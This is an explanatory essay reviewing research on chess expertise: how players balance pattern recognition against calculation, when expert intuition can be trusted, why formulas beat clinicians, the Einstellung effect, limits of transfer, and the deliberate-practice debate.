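The champions rarely made mistakes when they moved fast, but the ones they made were large, worth more than a pawn on average. They made more mistakes on the moves they thought about longest, though these were smaller. Long thought may have prevented the worst errors in positions too hard to solve completely.

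Players evidently have some sense of when thinking will help. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied this in more than 12 million Lichess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. For each position, they compared the move an engine picks after looking one half-move ahead with the move it picks after looking 15 half-moves ahead. The difference in the chance of winning between the two moves is what a player could gain by calculating.

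Players thought longer when calculation could improve their chances more. In ten-minute games, they spent nearly seven seconds more on a position where calculation could add 40 percentage points to the chance of winning than on one where it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about two thirds of a second. Stronger players matched their time to the possible gain more closely than weaker players did, but Russek and colleagues describe the difference between the two groups as modest.

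A player can't know what a calculation will turn up before doing it, so they need a quicker way to judge whether a position deserves the time. Russek and colleagues predicted thinking times better when they replaced the actual gain from thinking longer with an estimate of the gain a player might expect beforehand. Competitive players train their feeling for critical positions, and that feeling may come from recognising patterns that have led to trouble before. If so, some of the benefit of having more time also depends on recognition, because players use it to decide where to spend that time.

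## Whether stronger players also search more

Extra time usually improves a strong player's moves, so search must contribute something, but this doesn't show that strong players search more than weak ones. De Groot's grandmasters looked hardly any further ahead than his expert-class players. Later researchers got different results with weaker players and harder positions.

### Measuring a search that nobody can see

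Suppose a player thinking aloud mentions a bishop capture, a reply and a queen move. She then goes back to the capture and tries a different reply, and finally considers a line of four half-moves that begins with a knight move. Psychologists would count three episodes, each starting from the position on the board. They are three, two and four half-moves long, so her maximum depth of search is four and her mean depth is three. Breadth is the number of alternatives she considers at one point, which is two for the first move. A selective player considers only a small share of the legal moves, ideally the right ones.

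These counts depend on what players choose to say. A master who doesn't mention an obvious recapture will seem to have looked fewer moves ahead than a beginner who does.

A newer method relies on the moves people play. Researchers write a program that evaluates positions and looks ahead, then adjust its settings until it tends to choose the same moves as a particular person. If it matches her best when it looks five half-moves ahead, they infer that she looks about that far ahead too. The inference is sound only if the program chooses moves in roughly the way people do.

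### Holding's rival theory

Dennis Holding, a critic of the chunking theory, called his own theory SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge. He proposed that players choose a move by looking ahead and judging the positions they reach, and that they rely on general knowledge for both rather than on thousands of specific patterns. He also argued that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in search depth between stronger and weaker players.

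Holding's 1982 experiment with Reynolds is the strongest test of the idea that pattern recognition alone explains chess skill. In ordinary positions, strong players recognize more patterns and may also search better, so it is unclear which advantage produces their better moves. The experiment used partly random positions to remove the first advantage. After seeing a position for eight seconds, stronger players neither remembered nor evaluated it better than weaker players, but they still chose better moves after a few minutes of thought.

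In 1999 Schultetus and Neil Charness found some support for the chunking theorists' reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine. According to Gobet and Charness, the pair repeated the experiment but asked players to recall the position again after choosing a move. The stronger players again had no advantage after the first brief look, but they remembered more at the end. Schultetus and Charness concluded that these players had formed new patterns while thinking. That is possible, but the players may equally have remembered more because they had analysed the position better and so understood it better, an explanation Holding could accept.

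The experiments show that masters do not win just by recognising the position in front of them, and Chase and Simon never thought they did.

Gobet and Simon point out that SEEK is also incomplete. Holding suggested that masters play well in fast games by quickly identifying a goal and searching around it. He didn't explain how they find the goal so quickly, and recognition is the obvious candidate.

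### Half a half-move per 200 points

In 1981 Charness gave players rated from 1284 to 2004 up to ten minutes per position. Mean search depth rose by about 0.5 half-moves for every 200 Elo points.

Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, found nearly the same slope, 0.6 half-moves, when he gave de Groot's position A to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels:

| | Masters | Expert class | Class A | Class B |
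|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean depth, in half-moves | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| All moves mentioned | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Different first moves | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes before starting to search | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The masters mentioned about as many moves as the Class A players but spread them over half as many first moves. The pattern theory predicts this, since a player who recognises the promising moves can ignore the rest. The difference in mean depth supports Holding's theory, but that theory also suggests that masters should mention more moves in total, and the differences in total moves were not statistically reliable.

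Maximum depth didn't differ reliably either, and knowing when to stop searching may matter more for a strong player than being able to continue. The longest line, 23 half-moves, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way, so he kept going until he reached a very simple endgame.

Search measures also explained only part of why stronger players chose better moves. Elo ratings accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in move quality, and for 18 per cent after Gobet removed the effects of search depth and the number of moves mentioned. Recognition may account for much of that 18 per cent, but Gobet didn't measure it, and some could come from searching the right lines.

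It is unclear whether search depth keeps rising among the strongest players. Charness suggested that it levels off around the expert class. In a study by Pertti Saariluoma, masters rated around 2200 mentioned 52 moves on average, while an international master (the rank between master and grandmaster) and a grandmaster averaged 23 and looked less far ahead. Charness also followed a Canadian player for nine years, from a rating of 1600 to 2300, and found no significant increase in depth. At a rate of 0.5 half-moves per 200 points, depth should have risen by about 1.75 half-moves. A change of that size can easily go undetected in one player's results, but most of this player's improvement probably came from something other than looking further ahead.

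### Positions that demand more

Position A may be too easy to reveal how far masters can search. A player who knows enough to judge the final positions needs to look no more than nine half-moves ahead to see that White is winning. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* shows how much the need to plan ahead depends on the task. In its puzzle, people collect gems on a grid without passing through the same point twice. In some versions they can always go to the nearest gem, but in others this leads to a dead end and they have to plan up to eight gems ahead.

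Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave chess players more complex positions and found that skilled players searched more, faster and deeper. Some of their figures for strong masters were ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli (2003), in *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, describes the experiment in detail. Four players had up to half an hour for each of three positions. One was a complicated position from de Groot's study, and the other two each had a single winning solution, which Campitelli told the players to find. These are the mean depths in half-moves:

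| | Grandmaster (2550) | International master (2500) | Expert class (2100) | Class B (1750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's position | 4.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Endgame | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| Middle game | 19.0 | 16.3 | 7.2 | not available |

Campitelli calculates that search depth rose by 2.4 half-moves per 200 rating points, four times Gobet's figure. Campitelli uses 13.8 as the grandmaster's average, but the three values in the table average 10.8, which lowers the slope to about 2. Even that slope is probably too high, because the Class B player's average leaves out the position that the two masters searched most deeply.

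The masters' greater depth also comes mostly from that middle-game position. In the endgame, the expert-class player and both masters found the best move, and the expert-class player looked furthest ahead on average. The masters' lead was more consistent in the number of moves they mentioned, which was between 1.7 and 3.8 times the expert-class player's number in each position. Searching more didn't always lead to a better choice. In de Groot's position, the grandmaster mentioned 310 moves and the Class B player 90, but Campitelli rated the Class B player's choice higher.

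The experiment shows that masters can search very deeply when a position requires it. One of the grandmaster's lines reached 39 half-moves. But four players are too few to show how depth normally changes with skill. Results from the same position also show how much these measurements depend on effort. Max Euwe, a stronger player than Campitelli's grandmaster, had spent seven minutes on it for de Groot and mentioned only 25 moves.

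Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, tested 22 players, including six grandmasters, on two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the other players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. But the researchers judged that their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Masters seem to search deeply when they need to, and many positions don't require it.

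### Learning to plan in a simpler game

Chess is too complicated for researchers to fit a good model to each player's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) instead used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

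Their program first gives a position a quick score. It counts certain features, which are mostly small arrangements of pieces, and adds them up according to their importance:

value = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *f* is the number of times a feature appears and each *w* is its weight. It then looks ahead along the line that currently seems best for both sides, scores the new positions, revises its opinion and drops moves that look bad. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random errors to the scores and overlooks some features.

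The researchers fitted these settings to each person and measured planning depth as the length of the line the program scored highest. The program predicted 41 per cent of the moves they had left out of the fitting. It also gave some indication of how long people thought and which squares they looked at, which is evidence that people were doing something like this search.

Thirty people then played five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. By the end, they planned roughly one move deeper, counting both players' moves, and overlooked fewer features. The researchers attribute 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' feature weights didn't improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, who started with worse weights, the weights improved over the first 100 games, along with depth and attention. People evidently gain from learning which features matter when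 they don't already know, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect this knowledge to help more in chess, where many important features aren't obvious.

The estimated depths, typically four to six moves, are probably too high because the program often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. A more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimates, but depth still increases with experience.

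A more serious worry is that the program could count a learned pattern as deeper planning. Suppose a player learns that a certain arrangement always wins and plays for it without calculating. If the program's features don't include that arrangement, it can find the same move only by looking further ahead, so the player will appear to plan more deeply. Van Opheusden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out missing features, although they still found the increase in depth with other versions of the program. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes the game's key features as hard to identify and uses neural networks to estimate how much better a model could predict people's moves.

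In their commentary *Searching for answers* (2023), Gobet and Waters, who helped develop the chunking theory, accept that the players searched deeper as they improved, but note that the game is relatively simple. All the players were also still new to it. A hundred games is very little compared with a chess master's experience, so the study is better evidence about how novices improve than about what separates a grandmaster from a master.

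Later work also suggests that people don't start out planning deeply. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a shallow model that uses a simple evaluation with a model based on van Opheusden's program, which looks about five moves ahead. The paper proposes the shallow model for how people think about an unfamiliar game.

Chess novices provide some evidence for the importance of patterns. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports that, among 51 university students with six months to two years of basic training, those who recalled real positions better tended to have higher estimated ratings. This correlation doesn't justify the word "drives", because practice could improve both recall and play.

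### Rivals, or parts of one process?

Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better recognition might lead to deeper search. In a memory test, their stronger players were better at reconstructing exactly the features that the program uses to evaluate a position. If players see these features faster and more clearly, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

Gobet makes a similar argument about templates, but points out that they can also reduce search. A template that suggests a move leaves the player more time to search deeper, while one that supplies an evaluation lets the player stop sooner. Gobet proposes that players learn the moves first and the evaluations later, in which case depth would rise with skill and then fall, as in Saariluoma's study. However, he proposed this order after seeing the results. Because the theory allows depth to go either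 way, measurements of depth can't support it much until someone uses it to predict where the turning point will be.

Recognition can look like search in a researcher's records. When Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, they usually chose the familiar one, although it took more moves. A master who remembers such a sequence can recite eight half-moves without working any of them out, and a researcher would still record a search depth of eight.

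Recognition and search are therefore better understood as parts of one process than as rival explanations of skill. Campitelli's two masters were strong at both. With only ten seconds for each of 49 difficult tactical problems, which left almost no time to search, the grandmaster solved 23 and the international master 18, while the expert-class player solved four and the Class B player two. But the masters still missed more than half of the problems. When they had half an hour for the middle-game position, they found the winning move after following lines that averaged more than 16 half-moves.

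## When trained recognition fails

More practice might have helped Campitelli's grandmaster with the problems he missed, because chess has many patterns that reliably indicate good moves. An investor who feels sure that a share will rise may have no such patterns to learn. Recognition can fail because the environment has no reliable patterns, or because the expert matches the situation to the wrong pattern.

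### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired the fire commanders he studied, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of judgment. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

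The two men expected to disagree about expert intuition. In 2009, after several years of work, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they agreed about most of it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Skilled intuition is recognition, as Simon thought.
2. Recognition can be reliably right only if the environment contains valid cues, which are observable features reliably linked to what will happen or to which action will work.
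3. The expert must have had a chance to learn these cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.
4. People can't tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from such learning, because a wrong intuition can feel as compelling as a right one.

Anyone deciding whether to trust an expert's intuition should consider the environment and the expert's history of learning it, and give little weight to the expert's confidence.

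Experts can use cues they can't name. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings. This is better evidence of skilled intuition than the fire study, in which nobody could check whether the commanders had decided correctly.

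A cue can be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill lets her find bets that pay off on average.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on how consistent the information is. Someone who reads the same rumour in three newspapers may feel three times as sure, even though all three got it from one source. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70 per cent of the time.

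### Fires, shares and the next twenty years

Chess, with its fixed rules and clear results, meets both conditions very well. Fire command probably meets them less well. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building shows some warning signs before it collapses, and experienced commanders have seen many fires and talked about many more. But they see only the outcome of the plan they chose, so they may never learn that another would have worked better.

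Share prices are different for a reason unrelated to skill. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would buy it at once, raising the price until the information was no longer useful. An analyst may therefore be good at judging whether a company will succeed and still be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap.

Kahneman and Klein rely on a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists made long-term political forecasts that were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. As an example, they ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female.

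That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A person who forecasts events ten years ahead gets very little feedback in a career, so the experts might have failed for lack of practice even if some valid cues existed. In a LessWrong overview of research on expertise, Stuart Armstrong cites work by Barbara Mellers and others suggesting that training, teamwork and keeping track of the best forecasters can improve geopolitical predictions. Those predictions mostly concerned the coming months, so they don't refute Kahneman and Klein on the long term, but they suggest that politics gradually becomes unpredictable as the forecast reaches further ahead.

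The reasoning also becomes circular if people call an environment valid whenever its experts do well, then use its validity to explain why they do well. Kahneman and Klein admit that validity is not always easy to determine, and that nobody could have been sure of Tetlock's result beforehand. The argument about share prices avoids this circularity, as would a formula that predicted outcomes from the same information the experts had.

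### Which professions have real experts?

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on experienced people in many occupations. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists:

| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
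| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most people in the second row have to predict what others will do. Many in the first row judge things that stay the same while being examined, such as soil and grain. Shanteau counted this as an advantage, along with predictability and good feedback.

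The lists are only a rough guide, partly because researchers use different standards. Some compare an expert with colleagues, and others with the best available formula. An experienced clinician who beats a novice but loses to the formula could count as an expert in one study but not in another.

Kahneman and Klein think that nearly every profession belongs in the third row. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. So it makes more sense to ask whether a person is expert at a particular task than whether a profession has experts. This uneven skill also helps explain overconfidence, since people who get good feedback on one task may feel equally sure about a similar task where they have had hardly any.

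### Kind and wicked environments

Practice can even make judgment worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment kind if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of a weather forecaster, who works in a kind environment because she soon finds out whether it rained. Hogarth contrasts her with an emergency room doctor, who often doesn't learn whether she was right because her patients soon go home or move to another ward.

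Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. Since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, and each new case made him trust his hunches more.

A milder version is common in ordinary work. A manager who hires on instinct sees how her recruits turn out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. If most applicants are good, she will see years of apparent successes even if her instinct is useless.

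### Why a simple formula can beat an expert

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from grades to violence. The formulas did better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

A larger review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 compared the accuracy of formulas and experts across 136 studies, mainly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and experts in 8. Neither had a clear advantage in the other 65, nearly half of the total.

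An experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps explain why. Twenty-nine clinicians used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out how much weight they seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales, then used a formula with those weights to judge new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, although it was based only on that clinician's own judgments.

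The clinicians must have been inconsistent. People often judge the same case differently on two occasions, perhaps because they are tired or have just seen a similar patient. Suppose a clinician's scores would correlate at 0.40 with the truth if she applied her own weights perfectly. If random variation makes up half the variance of her actual judgments, the correlation falls to 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28. The formula applies the same weights without random variation, so its correlation stays at 0.40.

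Formulas also have an advantage where cues are weak. A feature that raises the chance of an outcome from 10 to 13 per cent is very hard to notice from experience, but a statistician with enough records can find it. People usually find simple, strong cues too, if they get good feedback. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians overlooked a highly valid cue that the formula used.

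They add that machines also do better when a task is almost perfectly predictable, such as running an airport train, because people's attention sometimes lapses. This explanation is incomplete. Chess is also highly valid, and engines beat masters by choosing better moves, not just by avoiding lapses.

A formula also needs stable conditions and many similar past cases, which a commander at an unusual fire doesn't have. The success of formulas therefore doesn't mean he should ignore his intuition.

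### A familiar win that hides a better one

Even in a kind environment with excellent cues, an expert can recognise the wrong thing. One form of this is the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set), in which a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps the person from finding a better one.

Abraham Luchins demonstrated the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from seeing a better one, in 1942 with imaginary water jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After five problems of this type, Luchins gave people two that also had a much shorter solution, and over 80 per cent missed it. On a later problem that only a shorter method could solve, 64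 per cent of the people who had practised the long method failed, compared with 5 per cent of a group who had not.

Those people had practised for a few minutes. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether experts make the same mistake, building on earlier chess experiments by Saariluoma. They showed 34 strong players a position in which White could win by a smothered mate, a famous sequence that players learn early. White gives up the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, and a knight then delivers checkmate. This took five moves, but a less familiar checkmate took only three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win.

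Players who missed the shorter win saw the position again with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter win intact. All of them now found it, so they clearly had the knowledge they needed.

Bilalić and colleagues also gave only the changed position to 24 weaker players. They could then ask how weak a player without the distraction has to be to do as badly as an expert with it:

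| Players who saw both solutions (average rating) | Found the shorter win | Closest weaker group, who saw only the shorter one | Found it | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (2554) | 100% | none | – | – |
| International masters (2443) | 50% | Class A (1895) | 63% | 548 |
| Masters (2305) | 18% | Class B (1677) | 13% | 628 |
| Expert class (2129) | 0% | Class C (1506) | 0% | 623 |

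The familiar solution thus lowered these players' performance on this problem by about 600 Elo points. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% against them. However, each group had only six to eleven players, and the last row is the least informative because two groups that both score zero could still differ in ability.

Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed typically searched for eight or nine seconds, longer than the grandmasters, who needed about seven to succeed, so lack of effort doesn't explain the failures. After seeing both solutions, twelve other experts guessed that 59 per cent of the expert-class players would find the shorter one, but none did.

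In a second experiment, 36 players looked for the best move. In one position the familiar move lost by force, so choosing it was a more serious mistake than winning in five moves instead of three. Only 13 per cent of the expert-class players found the right move there, compared with 75 per cent of the international masters and grandmasters combined.

### Where the players' eyes went

Bilalić and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of a new group of expert-class players. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) reports that players who had found the smothered mate said they were searching for a better solution, but kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the smothered mate. A review by the same researchers, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), compares them with players who saw a version of the position without the smothered mate. These players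 first divided their attention evenly, then concentrated on the squares for the shorter win just before announcing it.

So the first pattern seems to direct the search meant to check it. The effect also lingers. Players who had first seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to solve the changed version, while players of similar strength who had not seen the earlier position took 37.

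Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to this. They tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions that resembled a well-known checkmate, but where the checkmate didn't quite work. When the familiar move was still fairly good, eight players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts did. Looking a few moves ahead is often enough to rule out a blunder, but it gives players no reason to give up a familiar move that is still fairly good.

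Similar errors occur outside chess. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which they encountered the problem. They also cite accidents in which nuclear power station operators stuck to a well-practised routine after a fault had made it inappropriate.

### Why the best players escaped more often

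In the second experiment, the international masters and grandmasters found the best move in the four harder positions 92 per cent of the time, the masters 69 per cent and the expert-class players 35 per cent. This counts against the popular idea that experts become more rigid as they learn more. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that players overcome inflexibility by gaining more expertise.

The strongest players saw the best move immediately in half of the cases, compared with 9 per cent for expert-class players. They were also more likely to find it later if they didn't see it at once. In the three positions where some players saw the best move immediately, the strongest players went on to find it in 11 of the 12 remaining cases, and the expert-class players in 11 of 32. A larger library of patterns could explain both advantages if rare patterns in it are easier to retrieve.

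But the strongest players may have been just as distracted. Their 92 per cent success rate is close to the 91 per cent of Class A players who saw the positions without the familiar solution, so they too performed about 600 points below their rating. A grandmaster who plays 600 points worse can still solve a problem that a decent club player can. The experiment shows that grandmasters fail less often, which is what matters in a game, but it doesn't show that a familiar idea distracts them less.

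A third experiment used a harder problem. Twelve specialists in one opening correctly rejected a standard plan, then saw a similar position in which small changes made the plan good. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the seven other players did. Every player had seen the earlier positions first, so it is unclear how many of the seven failed because those positions misled them and how many because the problem was too hard.

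### How far a library reaches

Serious chess players specialise in certain openings, and each opening tends to lead to its own kinds of position. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet compared players of similar strength who specialised in different openings. Players remembered positions and solved problems from their own specialism about as well as people rated 200 points higher. Chassy and Gobet write in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (2011) that a grandmaster outside her specialism would play only at the level of a master.

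Some of a master's knowledge is narrower still. Chassy and Gobet analysed more than 76,000 games and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each useful in only one position. The figure depends on assumptions about how many alternatives players learn at each turn, but stronger players clearly followed known openings for longer.

Changing the rules can also make knowledge less useful. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. The experts still played better than the novices, but deep changes to the game's structure hurt the experts' play more than the novices'.

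Chess experts have no advantage over novices in a task that has nothing to do with chess, even if it uses a chess board and pieces. Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) found that experts beat novices on a visual search task that required them to recognise chess patterns. Their advantage disappeared in another task that used the same boards and pieces but didn't require this.

Researchers have studied far more extensively whether chess improves thinking in general, because many schools teach chess in the hope that it will. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of many studies. Chess players scored half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, equivalent to 7 or 8 points on an IQ scale, and stronger players tended to score higher than weaker players. This could mean that chess makes people smarter, or that smart people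 are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

Experiments with children can separate the two explanations. Chess lessons seemed to raise children's results by 0.34 standard deviations overall, and by 0.38 in mathematics. But most of these experiments compared the chess pupils with children who did nothing special. Any new activity might excite children and raise their teachers' expectations, so a fair test also gives the other group something new to do. Only one of the chess experiments did this, and it found an effect of 0.10.

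One study is weak evidence, so Sala and Gobet also draw on studies of other kinds of training. The effect of music lessons fell from 0.25 to 0.03 when the comparison group also had a new activity, and that of memory training fell from 0.18 to 0.05. They conclude that skills rarely transfer between loosely related fields. *Near and far transfer* disputes the finding on music. It reanalyzes data from a later paper by Sala and Gobet, finds an effect of 0.23, and argues that Sala and Gobet had treated the music groups and the comparison groups differently.

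None of these children became masters, so the experiments can't rule out wider benefits from ten years of serious chess. Still, the evidence fits the view that learned chess patterns have a very limited range of use. A player's specialism is worth about 200 rating points, a much larger body of chess knowledge remains useful in unfamiliar positions, and little of it seems to help with anything else. Chess players' higher test scores are compatible with this view, since general ability may help people learn the patterns even if learning them doesn't improve general ability.

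When experts don't recognise a familiar pattern, they fall back on slower methods. Outside their specialism, the chess players considered more alternatives and followed each less deeply, much as weaker players do. Klein's commanders pieced together an explanation of what they saw, or imagined a plan and looked for flaws. Good doctors notice that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Experts may also ask someone with more relevant experience, as the crews at the burning oil tank did. But first they have to notice that the case is unfamiliar, and the players who found the smothered mate had no such warning, because the pattern they recognised was real and did win the game.

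## What it takes to build the library

An expert's skill in using the library is weak evidence of how much reasoning went into building it. A chess player could learn the smothered mate by working out why Black has to take the queen and why the king then has no square left, and repeating this in game after game until she no longer needs to. Or she could see the pattern so often that she remembers it. Either way, years later she could spot it in a second.

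### Reasoning that speeds up, or patterns that pile up

Chase and Simon had the first way in mind when they described fast perception taking over from slow reasoning. They never followed a player as he improved, so this was a general remark about skill rather than a finding, and their theory doesn't depend on it. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience*, describe the theory as one in which practice comes first, because experience lets players learn more patterns. A player could get that experience without much reasoning.

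CHREST learns by storing patterns from masters' games without reasoning about them. If people can learn this way too, someone who knows nothing about chess should be able to build a store of patterns just by studying board positions.

Gobet and Jackson (2002), in *In Search of Templates*, tried this with two psychology students, CE and JD, who didn't know the rules. In each of 15 sessions, the students studied 20 positions from masters' games for a minute and a half each and rebuilt them on a computer. They then took a test with 20 positions shown for five seconds each, four of them random. CHREST went through the same training. Recall of real positions roughly followed the curve

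percentage recalled = *a* × *N*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of the session. These are the values on the fitted curves:

| | Session 1 | Session 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 18% | 35% |
| CHREST, trained like CE | 19% | 32% |
| JD | 18% | 42% |
| CHREST, trained like JD | 29% | 37% |

For CE, *b* was 0.24, so doubling the number of sessions multiplied her recall by about 1.18. She made that gain by the second session, but needed two more sessions for the next gain of the same proportion and four more for the one after that. Neither student improved reliably on random boards.

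In an earlier experiment with the same software, Class A players recalled 32 per cent of real positions. The students reached the level of these strong amateurs after at most seven and a half hours of looking at boards. The comparison slightly overstates their skill, because a quarter of the real positions in their tests came from the training. But Gobet and Jackson cite a study by Ericsson and Harris, who trained a novice until she could recall real positions as well as a master.

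CHREST did reasonably well, given that Gobet and Jackson did not adjust its settings to fit the students. It correctly predicted that they would recall no more than about three chunks at a time. But it learned more slowly than they did, and its largest chunks were smaller than theirs, especially JD's. The students may have had help that the program lacked. Both mentioned noticing chains of pawns, while CHREST had to learn "pawn", then the column, then the row, before it could store a single pawn on its square.

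Gobet and Jackson also looked for templates. About half of the students' larger chunks in training, and 30 per cent in the tests, shared at least four pieces with a template that CHREST had learned. Four shared pieces is a loose standard, and most of them belonged to the template's fixed core. CE usually placed none of the pieces that should have filled the slots, so these results are better evidence for large chunks than for templates.

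The study shows that exposure can build a memory for chess positions in people who couldn't play a legal game. But the students had no moves or evaluations linked to the patterns they had memorized. Ericsson and Harris's novice is the extreme case, recalling positions as well as a master without having a master's skill at the game.

Gobet and Charness describe an experiment on how beginners learn what to do with a pattern. Novices studied examples of smothered mates and then tried new problems. They could solve problems that looked like the examples, but not ones that required the same principle in a position that looked different. Although they were trying to reason by analogy, they mostly learned what the examples looked like.

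Exposure alone may not be enough for stronger players. *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* (Lane and Chang, 2018) found that players who know more about chess remember positions better than equally experienced players who know less. But any measure of experience is rough, because two people can play the same number of games while only one of them concentrates.

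### Ten years, or ten thousand hours

Chase and Simon's estimate that a master needs at least ten years became the starting point for a much stronger theory. In 1993 Anders Ericsson and two colleagues studied violinists at a music academy. As Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) recount in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by age 20, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. Ericsson called this deliberate practice, meaning activities designed specifically to improve performance, rather than playing for fun or money. He argued that it largely explains why some people become better than others, without invoking innate talent.

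Chess players don't fit the round numbers very well. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) cite a survey of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club. Those who had become masters reported needing between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of serious study to do so. At twenty hours a week, the fastest would have taken less than three years and the slowest nearly 23. These figures rely on players' memories of their youth, but bad memory alone is unlikely to produce an eightfold difference.

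Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies from many fields. Their corrected figures show that deliberate practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in performance at games (first reported as 26), 23 per cent in music, 20 in sports, 5 in education and 1 in professions. An earlier analysis of six chess studies gave 34 per cent after adjusting for errors in measuring practice and skill. Practice therefore leaves most of the differences between players unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with Ericsson's claim.

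As with the blitz results, the share of variance explained by practice doesn't measure how much of a player's skill comes from practice. Hambrick and colleagues note that everyone may improve with training even if those who train most are not the best. In *Deliberate Practice*, Campitelli and Gobet (2011) conclude from chess studies that a great deal of deliberate practice is necessary but not sufficient for mastery.

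Ericsson and Harwell (2019) defend the theory by returning to the original definition of deliberate practice, in which a teacher helps each student set goals and the student works on them alone. Most studies in the meta-analysis had counted other kinds of practice too. The complaint is reasonable because people probably learn more from an hour of practice with a good plan than without one. But Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies on such grounds, and Hambrick and colleagues show that he had earlier used several of them to support his theory. One was a chess study he had praised for "the most compelling and detailed evidence". Excluding nearly all the data makes the theory hard to disprove, but it also leaves little reason to believe it.

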